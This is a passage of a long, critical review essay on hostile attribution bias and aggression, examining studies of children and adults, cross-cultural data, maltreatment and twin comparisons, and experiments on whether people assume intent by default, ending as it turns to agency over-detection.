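There is less evidence for adults, but it also links hostile attribution to aggression. Klein Tuente, Bogaerts and Veling (2019), in *Hostile attribution bias and aggression in adults*, reviewed 25 studies and found small to medium associations in groups ranging from students to forensic psychiatric patients. They call their conclusions preliminary because most of the studies measured hostile attribution and aggression at a single point in time, and the quality of the hostile attribution measures varied.

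Questionnaires can produce larger correlations than the averages for children. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hostile Attribution Bias and Anger Rumination Sequentially Mediate the Association*, gave 600 Chinese undergraduates eight stories, such as one about someone cutting in front of them at a coffee shop, and asked how likely various hostile explanations were. The ratings correlated at 0.37 with self-reported reactive aggression, equivalent to a d of about 0.8. They did not measure proactive aggression, so the result doesn't help settle the dispute above. The students also supplied both scores in one sitting, and anyone willing to admit to unflattering thoughts will tend to score high on both, whether or not hostile attribution leads to aggression.

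In an experiment on provocation, Puzzo, Hamid‐Saifullah and colleagues (2026) compared what people report with what they do (*The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*). They analysed data from 67 adults from the general population, after excluding 16 others whose data were poor or incomplete. Participants rated how well hostile and benign words fitted ambiguous sentences, and looked for faces in a rapid stream of images. People who notice one face are likely to miss another that follows within half a second, so the researchers tested whose attention angry faces would still capture.

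Then 53 of the 67 played a game in which they thought they were racing an opponent to press a key. Before each round they chose the volume and length of an unpleasant noise, such as fingernails on a chalkboard, that the opponent would hear after losing. They also saw the noise the opponent had supposedly chosen for them. There was no opponent, and the researchers made these noises progressively nastier to increase the provocation.

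People who made more hostile interpretations reported more aggression (a correlation of 0.36) and more antisocial behaviour (0.28). In the game, the correlation with the noise they chose was no higher than 0.15 and not significant. Puzzo and colleagues think that interpretation is more closely related to lasting tendencies, which questionnaires record, than to behaviour in the moment. However, with 53 people, a correlation of 0.15 is compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 0.4, so the result does not rule out a link.

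The study's main claim is that, under high provocation, people whose attention was drawn to angry faces chose harsher noises only if they also tended to interpret things as hostile. The six-step model would predict this if errors in noticing and interpreting reinforce each other. Under low provocation, the pattern was weaker and not significant.

Several problems make it worth waiting for a replication. The provocation had little effect on average, raising volume only from 3.49 to 3.89 on a 10-point scale and length from 3.27 to 3.79. The result was significant in one condition and not in the other, but that does not show that the two conditions differ. Participants on average missed angry faces more often than neutral ones, the reverse of what the task was designed to detect, and Puzzo and colleagues do not estimate how reliable the attention score is. The text and the table give different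 p-values for the separate effects of the two biases in the high-provocation analysis.

### What correlations at a single time leave open

All these correlations are between attribution and aggression measured at the same time. The 2019 meta-analysis excluded studies that measured the two at different times and used only data collected before any experimental manipulation.

A correlation like this would arise if Sam shoves other children because he thinks they are out to get him. It would also arise if his shoving came first and made him enemies, so that he now has good reason to expect hostility. He might also decide the bump was deliberate because he has already hit back and wants to justify it. Or he might have a bad temper that makes him both suspicious and violent, with neither causing the other. Larger samples and better questionnaires would measure the correlation more precisely but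 would not show which explanation is right.

General proneness to anger may explain part of the link between hostile attribution and reactive aggression. In data from Quan and colleagues, it correlated at 0.34 with hostile attribution and at 0.55 with reactive aggression. Among students equally prone to anger, the correlation between hostile attribution and reactive aggression would fall from 0.37 to about 0.23. Quan and colleagues interpret their results as a causal chain in which anger-prone people see hostility, brood on it and then lash out. A model of that chain fits their data well, but a model in which lashing out leads people to brood and see hostility could fit about as well, because the students answered everything in one session.

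Measuring at different times can at least show what came first. For example, *Peer Rejection and Social Information-Processing Factors* (Dodge, Lansford and colleagues, 2003) found that early rejection by peers predicted later growth in aggression. To find out whether hostile attribution causes aggression, researchers have to reduce it and see whether aggression falls.

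## Where hostile expectations come from and how they confirm themselves

In *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context*, Dodge, Malone and colleagues (2015) followed 1,299 children in nine countries for four years to see whether hostile attribution predicts aggression, and whether it does so everywhere. The children were about eight at the start and came from 12 groups of roughly 100 each. In the third year, interviewers told them ten stories about something another child did. For each story, they said whether the other child had done it by accident or on purpose, then picked one of three responses, one of which was aggressive. The researchers counted "on purpose" as a hostile attribution, although the question did not mention hostility.

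The children attributed hostility in 38.5% of episodes and chose aggression in 9.8%. They chose aggression after 19.6% of hostile attributions and 3.7% of benign ones, and the link was significant in every group.

These percentages don't match the study's main statistical result. The odds of an aggressive choice are 0.196/0.804 = 0.244 after a hostile attribution and 0.037/0.963 = 0.038 after a benign one, which gives an odds ratio of about 6.3. Dodge and colleagues report an odds ratio of only 1.46 from their statistical model (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.96), where 1 would mean no link.

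They do not explain the gap, but part of it probably comes from differences between children. The model is meant to compare each child's answers with that child's other answers, but the percentages seem to be pooled across all the children, because 38.5% of 19.6% plus 61.5% of 3.7% comes to the overall 9.8%. Pooling exaggerates the link between suspicion and aggression if some children are both more suspicious and more aggressive than others. Suppose no child's response depends on what they think the other child intended. If 22% of children say "on purpose" in 77% of stories and choose aggression in 45%, and the rest say "on purpose" in 28% and never choose aggression, the pooled rate of aggression would still be about 20% when children say "on purpose" and 4% when they do not.

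Pooling is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In that invented population, children's suspicion and aggression scores would correlate at about 0.77, but in the real data they correlated at 0.42. The sample sizes are also inconsistent, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. The model used 11,851 episodes, which at ten stories each would take at least 1,186 children, but the paper lists 1,093. So the link within a child is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

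In a four-week diary study by Alsem and colleagues, children's aggression rose in the weeks when their own hostile attributions rose (cited in Iselin, DeCoster and colleagues, 2025, *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment Among Adolescents*).

### Which comes first

Children and their mothers also rated the child's everyday aggression in the second, third and fourth years. Among children who had been equally aggressive in year 2, those who made more hostile attributions in year 3 later rated themselves as more aggressive. The standardised path was 0.18, so a child one standard deviation higher on hostile attribution would be expected to score 0.18 standard deviations higher on self-rated aggression. With the mothers' ratings, the path was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

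A child who likes to sound tough will score high on both the stories and the self-ratings, so the mothers' ratings were the better check, even though mothers may not see what happens at school. The mothers' ratings did not confirm the result. It is also unclear how long after the attributions the aggression was measured. Dodge and colleagues write in one place that they used the ratings from year 4 and in another that they combined years 3 and 4. If they combined them, some of the ratings come from the same year as the attributions.

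Aggression in year 2 also predicted hostile attribution in year 3, with paths of 0.14 from the children's ratings and 0.07 from the mothers'. These paths are about as large as those in the other direction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers measured attribution only once, so they could not compare children who had started out equally suspicious. They think that aggression and hostile attribution probably increase each other, and that explanation fits the data at least as well as a one-way effect.

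### Differences between groups

The groups differed a great deal:

| Group | Said "on purpose" | Chose aggression | Aggression, child's rating | Aggression, mother's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarqa, Jordan | 54% | 19% | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| Durham, US (Black) | 48% | 10% | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Naples, Italy | 46% | 13% | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| Rome, Italy | 46% | 15% | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Durham, US (Hispanic) | 43% | 4% | 7.7 | 8.5 |
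| Chiang Mai, Thailand | 39% | 9% | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Durham, US (white) | 38% | 4% | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| Medellín, Colombia | 38% | 7% | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| Kisumu, Kenya (Luo) | 38% | 28% | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Trollhättan, Sweden | 32% | 3% | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Manila, Philippines | 29% | 5% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Jinan, China | 17% | 3% | 4.4 | 6.0 |

Dodge and colleagues argue that differences in hostile attribution account for part of the differences in aggression. Across the 12 groups, average hostile attribution correlates at 0.64 with the children's ratings of aggression and at 0.39 with the mothers'. With only 12 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so only the correlation with the children's ratings is. They also tested a chain in which a child's group affects attribution, attribution affects the chosen response, and the response predicts everyday aggression. They count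 that test as support, but its p-value was 0.058, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

Manila does not fit the pattern. Its children were the second least suspicious, yet both they and their mothers reported a lot of aggression. The researchers suggest another mechanism may be at work there. Each group came from the schools of a single city, so its figures describe about 100 families rather than a whole country.

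The researchers think groups teach their children vigilance in response to real threats, such as political conflict or poverty. They sampled Naples and Rome separately because organised crime has a long history in Naples but not in Rome. Children in the two cities gave hostile explanations equally often, which is weak evidence against that idea.

A more specific proposal is that hostile expectations come from cultures of honour. Dodge and colleagues cite Richard Nisbett's account of the American South, where people are expected to retaliate when dishonoured and children supposedly learn to watch for provocation and readily see hostile intent. They see something similar in Elijah Anderson's account of young men in American cities who feel they must answer any sign of disrespect.

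But a norm of retaliation does not require a hostile bias. Where letting an insult pass invites more insults, the norm may only make people more willing to hit back. More suspicious groups do not always retaliate more. Hispanic children in Durham were somewhat more suspicious than children in Kisumu, but the children in Kisumu chose aggression more than six times as often.

Durham is in the South, and its white children, the study's closest match to Nisbett's subjects, were about average on hostile attribution and low on aggression. This is weak evidence against his account, because the children lived in a university city and the study had no northern group for comparison.

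### Maltreatment and family

A child whose parents hit him has good reason to expect to be hit again. In *Mechanisms in the cycle of violence* (1990), Dodge, Bates and Pettit found that children who had been physically abused in their first five years were more prone to hostile attribution when they started kindergarten, and that this helped to account for their aggression later that year.

The link seems to reach into adulthood. In *A defensive mindset*, Dodge, Bai and colleagues (2022) followed two samples of five-year-olds into their early thirties. They combined hostile attribution with other habits, such as thinking of aggressive responses and approving of retaliation, into a single measure. This measure accounted for 38% of the link between early abuse and adult imprisonment among 463 children from high-risk communities, and for 29% among 585 children from a more middle-class sample.

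However, these percentages come from correlations. A parent who is quick to take offence may hit the child, teach the child by example to do the same, and pass on genes that make the child irritable. The child would grow up suspicious and aggressive even if being hit had no such effect.

Twins allow a stricter test. Suppose one twin suffered more maltreatment than her sister. They grew up in the same home and, if they are identical, have the same genes, so neither can explain a difference between them. If maltreatment makes people suspicious, the twin who suffered more of it should be more suspicious. Johansson and colleagues made this comparison with Finnish women, who reported on their childhoods in 2006 and on hostile attribution and aggression in 2013. The table gives standardised paths, with 95% confidence intervals for the comparisons within pairs:

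| | All 2,167 women | Within 379 pairs of twins or sisters | Within 131 identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltreatment to hostile attribution | 0.15 | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.16) | 0.03 (−0.13 to 0.20) |
| Hostile attribution to aggression | 0.18 | 0.18 (0.08 to 0.28) | 0.08 (−0.08 to 0.24) |

In the full sample, the results fit the usual account, in which maltreatment leads to aggression partly through hostile attribution, but this indirect path accounted for only 0.03 of the total association of 0.22. Within twin pairs, the woman who had suffered more maltreatment was not reliably more inclined to see hostility than her sister. The twin who saw more hostility was still more aggressive, but not reliably so among identical twins.

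The twin study weakens the case that maltreatment causes hostile attribution but does not refute it. Both intervals for that path include 0.15, the figure for the full sample. Identical twins also reported very similar childhoods (a correlation of 0.69), so there were few large differences between them. If parents mistreat both daughters and both become suspicious, comparing them cannot reveal the effect. The women were also recalling their childhoods as adults, and few had suffered severe maltreatment.

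Genes may matter too. Identical twins' hostile attribution scores correlated at 0.36, and those of fraternal twins and sisters at 0.16. By a standard rule of thumb, which doubles the difference, genes would explain around 40% of the variation and the shared home none of it. The estimate is rough because both correlations are uncertain. More than half of the variation would remain even between identical twins, and some of that is measurement error.

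Evidence from Brazil also counts against maltreatment as a cause. Perrone, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, analysed data on 3,532 children in Pelotas. At age four, each child heard a story in which a bear tells a newcomer that she can't join a block game because the teacher said only two could play. The interviewer then asked whether the bear was mean or not mean. Among the 401 children with any reported maltreatment, 72.5% said "mean", compared with 70.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

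Other features of the family mattered more. Children were more likely to call the bear mean if their mothers were prone to hostile attribution (74.5% in the top third of mothers and 68.6% in the bottom third). The figure was 76% for children whose mothers had five to eight years of schooling and 65% for those whose mothers had at least 12. Children may copy their parents' explanations, but they also inherit their parents' genes, and this comparison cannot separate the two. The link between mothers' and children's attributions is also inconsistent across studies. Perrone and colleagues cite one British study in which mothers' attributions when the child was 18 months old predicted the child's own at age five, and another that found no link at ages five to seven.

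Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Harsh Parenting and Aggressive Behaviors in Male Juvenile Delinquents*, found that harsh parenting, bullying by peers, hostile attribution and aggression tended to occur together in 604 young male prisoners in China. But the prisoners reported all four themselves in a single half-hour session, so the results do little to show which caused which.

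### Does suspicion come first?

Dodge (2006), in *Translational science in action*, proposed that all young children at first read harm as hostile and begin to learn benign explanations in the third year of life. In his account, most children gradually adopt these explanations, but a small minority do not. The explanations of hostile attribution so far assume that children start out neutral and that something makes a few of them suspicious. If Dodge is right, maltreatment or rejection by peers might instead keep a child from unlearning suspicion.

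The Brazilian results seem to fit, but they are hard to compare with those of the nine-country study because the countries, stories and questions were all different. In Brazil, 70.5% of the four-year-olds called the bear mean, while 38.5% of the answers in the nine-country study, when the children were around ten or eleven, were hostile. A child who guessed between "mean" and "not mean" would say "mean" half the time, and the Dutch studies described earlier suggest that children give far more hostile answers to this wording than to an open question. The bear also turned the newcomer away on purpose, so the child had to judge whether a deliberate refusal was unkind rather than whether harm was an accident.

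Asking the same children the same question at different ages gives better evidence. Iselin and colleagues did this in six of the groups from the nine-country study, and the share of hostile answers fell from 43% at age 11 to 39% at nearly 14. This decline is small and comes long after the age at which Dodge expects the change to begin.

A toddler might also call a painful bump mean only because it hurt. Bad outcomes similarly swayed some of the slightly older children whom van Dijk and colleagues tested. If toddlers judge this way, benign attribution would develop later, as Dodge proposes, but this would not show that toddlers believe others mean to harm them.

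The Brazilian children's answers did not predict their behaviour. According to their mothers, children who had called the bear mean were 3% more aggressive at age six or seven than those who had not. After adjustment for family circumstances and other background factors, they were 2% less aggressive (confidence interval 9% less to 6% more). Perrone and colleagues note that Dodge's theory could explain this, because a habit that nearly every young child has, and most will lose, shouldn't predict much. But under that theory, the 30% who gave a benign answer had probably learned to do so early, and they were no less aggressive than the others.

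A single story is an unreliable test, but that probably doesn't fully explain the Brazilian result. Iselin and colleagues found a reliability of about 0.6 for ten stories, which implies about 0.13 for one. In the nine-country study, attribution correlated at 0.12 with mothers' ratings of aggression a year later. With a link of that strength, and if the bear story were as reliable as one of those ten, the children who said "mean" should have been about 13% more aggressive. The unadjusted Brazilian estimate had a confidence interval from 5% less to 12% more, which just excludes 13%. The link may also fade over the two or three years between the story and the mothers' reports.

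In terms of the six-step model, the response a child thought of predicted later aggression better than the child's interpretation of the bear's intent. About 13% of children said that in the newcomer's place they would do something aggressive, such as hit the others or kick the blocks over. At six or seven, these children were 18% more aggressive than the others, or 13% more after adjustment.

### Rejection and self-fulfilling suspicion

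Children whose classmates dislike them also have reason to expect hostility. Dodge, Lansford and colleagues (2003) found that early rejection predicts growth in aggression. They followed 259 children from the first years of school to the ages of 10 to 12, and 585 others from age five to eight. Rejection also predicted hostile attribution, which accounted for part of rejection's effect on aggression.

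Unlike a parent's violence, rejection can result partly from the child's own behaviour. A boy who expects a classmate to pick on him may be curt or shove first, and the classmate may then pick on him.

In *Behavioral Confirmation in Social Interaction* (1978), Snyder and Swann showed experimentally that expectations can produce this kind of evidence for themselves. Adult strangers competed in a reaction-time game in which they could disrupt each other with noise. The researchers told one player beforehand that the opponent was or was not hostile, regardless of what he was like. Opponents labelled as hostile, who knew nothing of the label, then showed more hostility than the others. They continued to do so with a new partner who had never heard the label if the researchers had encouraged them to see their use of the noise as a reflection of their own character, but not if the researchers had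 encouraged them to blame the situation.

Because the researchers chose the labels, the opponents' real characters cannot explain the difference. However, the game gave both players a weapon and a reason to use it, which made confirmation easier than it would be on a playground, where the other child can walk away.

A simple calculation shows how far such a process could go. Let hostility be the share of Sam's encounters in which other children really are hostile to him, and suppose it depends on how much hostility he perceived in the previous round:

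real hostility next round = 0.1 + 0.5 × perceived hostility

The 0.1 is the hostility Sam would meet even if he perceived none, and the 0.5 is how strongly his suspicion affects the way others treat him. Both numbers are made up. If Sam perceives hostility accurately, the hostility he meets settles at 0.2, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

Now suppose he always perceives 0.2 more hostility than there is. If the real level starts at 0.2, he perceives 0.4, so the next level is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. He then perceives 0.5, and the real level rises to 0.35, then 0.375, and eventually settles at 0.4. His bias has doubled the hostility he meets, so his prior of 0.4 from the earlier example would now be accurate, but he perceives 0.6.

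The result depends heavily on how strongly others react. If we replace 0.5 with 0.7, and lower the constant to 0.06 so that an accurate Sam still settles at 0.2, the same bias raises real hostility to about 0.67. The equation also implies that the damage is reversible. If Sam in the original example began to perceive hostility accurately, the real level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, then to 0.25, and continue towards 0.2.

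Real classmates may take longer to forget a child's aggression. *Chronic Childhood Peer Rejection is Associated with Heightened Neural Responses* cites evidence that rejected children tend to remain rejected over time and in different social settings. *The Perception of School Life From the Perspective of Popular and Rejected Students* reports that other children also expect worse of them and interpret their actions more negatively. So if a boy stops shoving people, they may still treat his accidental bumps as attacks.

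The best evidence for the whole loop in children comes from *Developmental cascades of peer rejection, social information processing biases, and aggression* (Lansford, Malone and colleagues, 2010), a study that assessed 585 children 12 times between kindergarten and third grade. Rejection predicted later problems in social information processing and later aggression. Processing problems predicted later rejection and aggression, and aggression predicted later rejection. A self-confirming process should produce this pattern, although the study's measure of processing covered more than hostile attribution.

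These are apparently the same 585 children as in the 2003 study of rejection and the middle-class sample of the 2022 study, so the three findings are not independent. Since nobody assigned children to be rejected, a lasting difference between them, such as a quick temper, could still explain part of the pattern.

The nine-country study suggests that the loop is much weaker from year to year than in the invented example. In the children's own ratings, the path from aggression to hostile attribution was 0.14 and the path back to aggression was 0.18. Their product is about 0.025, so a child who became one standard deviation more aggressive would become only a further fortieth of a standard deviation more aggressive through this loop. Measurement error makes both paths look weaker than they are, and yearly averages could hide an intense feud between two children.

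## Judging accidents under time pressure

Dodge proposed that young children read harm as hostile until they learn kinder explanations. Rosset argued in 2008 that adults also start by assuming intent, even when an action does no harm. If she is right, aggressive people's readiness to see intent may be a stronger form of a habit that everyone has.

In the first of her three experiments, participants read sentences such as "She broke the vase" and decided whether people generally do such things on purpose or by accident. One group had 2.4 seconds for each sentence and the other had 5 seconds. Eisenkoeck (2019), in *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action*, a doctoral thesis on Rosset's theory, repeated the experiment online with 294 people. The table gives the share of sentences that each group judged deliberate:

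| Type of sentence | Rosset, 2.4 s | Rosset, 5 s | Eisenkoeck, 2.4 s | Eisenkoeck, 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually accidental ("She broke the vase") | 22% | 15% | 32% | 27% |
| Usually deliberate ("He ripped the piece of paper") | 66% | 69% | 68% | 73% |
| Clearly accidental ("He sneezed from allergies") | 2% | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| Clearly deliberate ("She baked a cake") | 98% | 98% | 91% | 96% |

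Rosset's figures are as Eisenkoeck reports them. The 2% and 5% are probably swapped, because Eisenkoeck also writes that Rosset's hurried group called more of the clear accidents deliberate.

The first row is the main evidence for the theory. In both experiments, hurried participants judged significantly more of the usually accidental acts to be deliberate. But the effect is small. Rosset's gap of 7 percentage points is about one and a half sentences out of 22, and even her hurried participants called 78% of these acts accidental.

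Rosset explains the result with two stages of thought. The first is automatic and always produces the answer "on purpose". The second, slower stage can override that answer, but it takes effort and some knowledge of how accidents happen. To decide that a woman broke a vase by accident, you have to hold back the first answer and think of another cause, such as a slippery hand. Anything that hinders the second stage should therefore make people judge more acts as intentional. The theory doesn't predict that hurried people will usually say "on purpose", because 2.4 seconds may often be enough for both stages.

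Her other two experiments tested the theory without a time limit. In one, participants described the ambiguous acts in their own words, so the question did not remind them that an act might be an accident. They more often interpreted the acts as deliberate, even acts like breaking a vase. In the other, participants judged 12 sentences for either intent or pleasantness, and those who judged intent later remembered more of the accidental sentences. Rosset took this to mean that people had to think harder to call something an accident, because people remember better what they have thought about more. But accidents may also stand out more when people are judging intent, so better memory for them doesn't show that people first took them to be deliberate.

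### Guessing

Hurried people also guess more, and guessing could produce similar results. If the shorter limit made people guess on 20% of the ambiguous sentences, and half of their guesses were "on purpose", Rosset's 15% for the usually accidental acts would become 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 50 = 22%, which is what she found. Her 69% for the usually deliberate acts would fall to about 65%, and she found 66%. With the same guessing rate, Eisenkoeck's 27% and 73% would become 31% and 68%, and the observed figures were 32% and 68%.

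The second row of the table fits the two-stage theory less well. If people in a hurry default to judging acts as intentional, judgments of intent should rise for the usually deliberate acts too, or at least not fall. In both experiments they fell slightly, though neither drop was statistically significant.

The clear-cut sentences help show how much participants guessed. Rosset's hurried participants still got 98% of the clearly deliberate acts right, so they can't have guessed on as many as a fifth of those. They may still have guessed on the ambiguous ones, which take more thought. In Eisenkoeck's experiment, hurried participants made more mistakes on both kinds of clear-cut sentence, so some of them were probably guessing or not paying attention.

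Eisenkoeck therefore ran a second analysis without the participants who had made several such mistakes. Hurried participants still judged more of the usually accidental acts deliberate (28% against 23%), but they no longer judged fewer of the usually deliberate acts deliberate (74% in both groups). If guessing explained the first difference, it should also have lowered the hurried group's figure for the usually deliberate acts to about 69%. This favours Rosset only slightly, because the gap between 69% and 74% could be due to chance, and the exclusions removed 41% of the hurried group but only 21% of the other. The hurried people who remained may have been unusually quick readers or more inclined to go with their first impression.

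Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*, reject Rosset's theory outright. They report that hurried participants were no more likely than others to judge ambiguous acts deliberate. Their participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional acts than to intentional ones. This is evidence against Rosset's theory, which implies that judging an act unintentional needs an extra stage and should therefore take longer. It doesn't refute the theory on its own, because response speed also depends on how easy each sentence is.

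Their failure to find an effect of haste is not clear-cut. According to Eisenkoeck, their sample was smaller than Rosset's, and when they combined the two kinds of ambiguous sentence, hurried participants did give significantly more judgments of intent. But that increase is not good evidence for the theory, because guessing would also produce it. Without time pressure, the rate of intent judgments is further from 50% for usually accidental acts than for usually deliberate ones, so guessing raises the rate for accidental acts by more than it lowers the rate for deliberate ones.

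### Mental load

If the second stage takes effort, keeping people's minds busy should have the same effect as hurrying them. Eisenkoeck tested this with films that Moore and Pope developed in 2014. Each film shows a finger strapped to a keyboard key. The finger goes down, and the viewer has to say whether the person pressed the key or a hidden mechanism pulled the finger. Every film shows the same pulled finger, so "on purpose" is always a false alarm. Moore and Pope's participants gave that answer 64% of the time.

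Eisenkoeck's participants had to remember one digit, six digits or none while they watched. The extra load did not significantly change their judgments in either of two experiments, which had 42 and 323 people. The first was so small that it could detect only a large effect, but the second was a reasonable test. The theory could still be right if the load was too light, which is possible because people in the larger experiment remembered even six digits well.

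Participants in these two experiments also called the movement deliberate more than 60% of the time. But nothing in the films distinguished a press from a pull, so they had to rely on what they already expected, and most people who push down a key mean to. The results are good evidence that adults lean towards intent when they can't tell, but they don't show that people assume intent first and then have to overrule that assumption.

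### Alcohol

Alcohol weakens people's ability to hold back a first response, so drunk people should see more intent. Bègue, Bushman, Rosset and colleagues (2010) tested this in *There Is No Such Thing as an Accident* on French men who thought they were tasting food for a company. Half received cocktails with enough alcohol to raise their blood alcohol to about 0.10%, and half received cocktails without alcohol. Within each half, the researchers told some men that their drinks were alcoholic and others that they were not. When they falsely said a drink was alcoholic, they sprayed alcohol on the rim of the glass to make the claim convincing.

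Half an hour after getting their drinks, the men judged whether the acts described in 50 sentences were deliberate or accidental. Twenty of the sentences were ambiguous. Among the 80 men in the analysis, those who had drunk alcohol judged 43% of the ambiguous acts deliberate, compared with 36% for those who had not (d = 0.43). Guessing is unlikely to explain these results, because the men correctly classified 98% of the clearly deliberate acts and 99% of the clearly accidental ones.

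The result is fragile, however. Bègue and colleagues count the difference as significant, but their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual cutoff. The averages for the four groups are also odd:

| | Told the drink was alcoholic | Told it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Had alcohol | 40% | 45% |
| Had no alcohol | 40% | 32% |

Alcohol made a difference only among men who believed they weren't drinking it. If alcohol simply impairs the second stage, its effect shouldn't depend on what the men believed, but with about 20 men in each group, the pattern may be due to chance. People in bars usually know what they have drunk, so the most relevant comparison is between men who knew they had drunk alcohol (40%) and men who knew they had not (32%). That difference also falls just short of significance.

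### Age

Young children know less about how accidents happen and are worse at holding back a first response. In 2014, Rosset and Rottman therefore proposed that children learn to recognise accidents, rather than intentions, as they grow up. Eisenkoeck describes a 1978 experiment by Smith that fits this idea. Children watched short films, and four-year-olds called every movement intentional, even when an umbrella hooked someone's arm. Five-year-olds called only voluntary movements intentional, and six-year-olds answered much as adults did, distinguishing the intended effects of an action from the unintended ones. Some of the four-year-olds may not have understood the question, though.

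There is little sign of change after that age. Eisenkoeck gave the sentences to visitors to the Science Museum in London and analysed the answers of 312 people aged 12 to 67. Age explained less than 0.1% of the variation in how many of the usually accidental acts they judged deliberate. Among 46 pupils aged about nine to eleven, neither age nor IQ predicted the answers, although the group was small and its age range narrow. In the same study, 37 pupils, many of whom had also judged the sentences, watched the finger films and called the movement deliberate 53% of the time. Moore and Pope's adults did so more often, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

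None of these people had to hurry, so the younger ones may have had enough time to correct a first impression. A better test would put children and adults under the same time pressure. For now, the evidence on age supports the theory only for children younger than about six.

### Wording and real frequencies

English speakers often mark accidents by adding "by mistake" or using the passive ("the vase got broken"). A reader of "She broke the vase" could reasonably take the lack of such wording as a hint that she meant to. Rosset acknowledged that her results might reflect this language habit rather than how participants think about people.

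In *Syntax and intentionality*, Strickland, Fisher and colleagues (2014) asked participants to judge whether the subject or object of a sentence was acting intentionally, either in a hurry or with no time pressure. Hurried participants were more likely to judge that the subject was acting intentionally. In Rosset's sentences, the person whose intent is in question is always the subject. Her hurried participants may therefore have been using a quick rule for reading sentences, roughly "the subject meant to do it", which they would not apply to an event they saw for themselves.

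The finger films contain no sentences, so wording can't explain why their viewers lean towards intent. But when Eisenkoeck made it harder to think about the films, that preference did not get significantly stronger. So the evidence that people assume intent *first* comes mostly from studies that use sentences, where wording is a serious alternative explanation.

The sentences can also be ambiguous about what the person intended. If a man steps in a puddle, he meant to take the step but probably not to get wet. A participant who has to answer quickly may judge whether he meant to take the step, while one with more time may consider whether he meant to get wet, so they could give different answers and both be right.

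Rosset asked what is *generally* true of each act and did not compare the answers with records of real events. Some people do break vases in anger, and some house fires are arson. Without knowing how often such acts are deliberate, we can't say whether 15% or 22% is closer to the truth, or whether either group overestimated intent. However, real frequencies can't explain why haste changed the answers, because both groups judged the same kinds of acts.

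### From intent to hostility

Judging that someone acted on purpose is not the same as judging that they meant harm. The sentences in Bègue's experiment included "He deleted the email" and "She made a mark on the paper". A man who deletes an email on purpose is usually just tidying up. The researchers in these experiments did not ask participants whether the person was being mean, and the acts did not affect the participants.

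Bègue and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their finding helps explain why drunk people fight. In their example, a drunk man in a crowded bar takes a harmless bump as deliberate and gets angry. To link judgments of intent to aggression, they cite the 2002 meta-analysis of hostile attribution by Orobio de Castro and colleagues. The explanation is plausible, but Bègue and colleagues measured neither hostility nor aggression, so they did not test the steps it depends on, from perceived intent to hostility and from hostility to violence.

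The two biases may also be hard to separate in these data because, as Bègue and colleagues point out, most of their ambiguous acts had bad outcomes, and people are particularly ready to see intent behind harm. They even call a harmful side effect intentional when the person foresaw it but had a different goal, as when someone opens a factory to make money, knowing it will pollute a river. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* (Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2025) found that among 172 students this tendency was weaker in those who took longer to answer and who generally preferred to think things through. That fits Rosset's idea that reflection reduces judgments of intent, but the students chose their own pace, so other differences between quick and slow students could explain the result.

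Eisenkoeck suggests that the short time limit in the original experiment may have made people anxious, and that anxious people may see bad outcomes as threats and therefore as deliberate. In that case, haste would produce something closer to hostile attribution than to a general assumption of intent. Researchers could test this by hurrying people as they judge pleasant and unpleasant acts that are equally likely to be accidents. If people assume intent by default, haste should increase judgments of intent as much for "He made her laugh" as for "He made her cry".

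## The theory that humans over-detect agents

Rosset's participants knew that somebody had broken the vase and judged only whether she meant to. A related theory concerns events that perhaps nobody caused. According to this theory, people easily mistake a noise in the dark or a shape in the mist for a person or an animal, and belief in gods and ghosts grew out of such mistakes.

Discussions of the theory often mix three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people can recognise an agent from very slight cues. The second is that people over-detect agents, meaning that they mistakenly see agents more readily than they make similar mistakes about other things. The third and most ambitious is that a specialised mental device produces these false alarms and so leads to religious belief.

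### From moving shapes to a detection device

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animation of geometric shapes moving around a box and asked what they had seen. Nearly everyone described the shapes as if they were people interacting with anger or jealousy. They inferred these complicated motives from movement alone.

Supporters of the theory often cite this experiment as evidence of over-detection, but Heider and Simmel had designed the shapes to move like agents. Willard and Russell-Wilks point out in *Belief as explanation* (2025) that only living things and imitations of them move that way, and that in later experiments viewers stopped seeing agents when any one of the cues was changed or missing. Heider and Simmel's viewers didn't believe that the triangles were alive, and they correctly described the story that the experimenters had tried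 to tell. The experiment is good evidence that people are sensitive to signs of agency, but it doesn't show them over-detecting agents.

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie first argued in 1980 that religion comes from seeing agents where there are none, and he developed the idea in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993). He thinks everything we perceive is ambiguous, so perceiving something is like placing a bet. We bet on the possibility that matters most to us, even if it isn't the most probable, which is why a noise makes us think of a burglar before we think of the wind. Other people matter most to us, so we try a human-like interpretation first. It often seems to fit because humans can cause so many different things.

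Seeing a face in a cloud is very different from believing in a god. Willard and Russell-Wilks cite evidence that people correct such impressions within about a quarter of a second, and even Guthrie accepts that people often dismiss them.

In 2000, the psychologist Justin Barrett named the supposed mechanism the hypersensitive agency detection device (HADD), also called the hyperactive agency detection device. He expected it to be most active when people are hunting or think that something may be hunting them. He and Jonathan Lanman argued in 2008 that people override most false alarms, but that the remaining ones can strengthen and spread beliefs in spirits that a culture already has. Barrett has also used the theory to make the stronger claim that the device explains why such beliefs exist at all.

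### Why false alarms might pay

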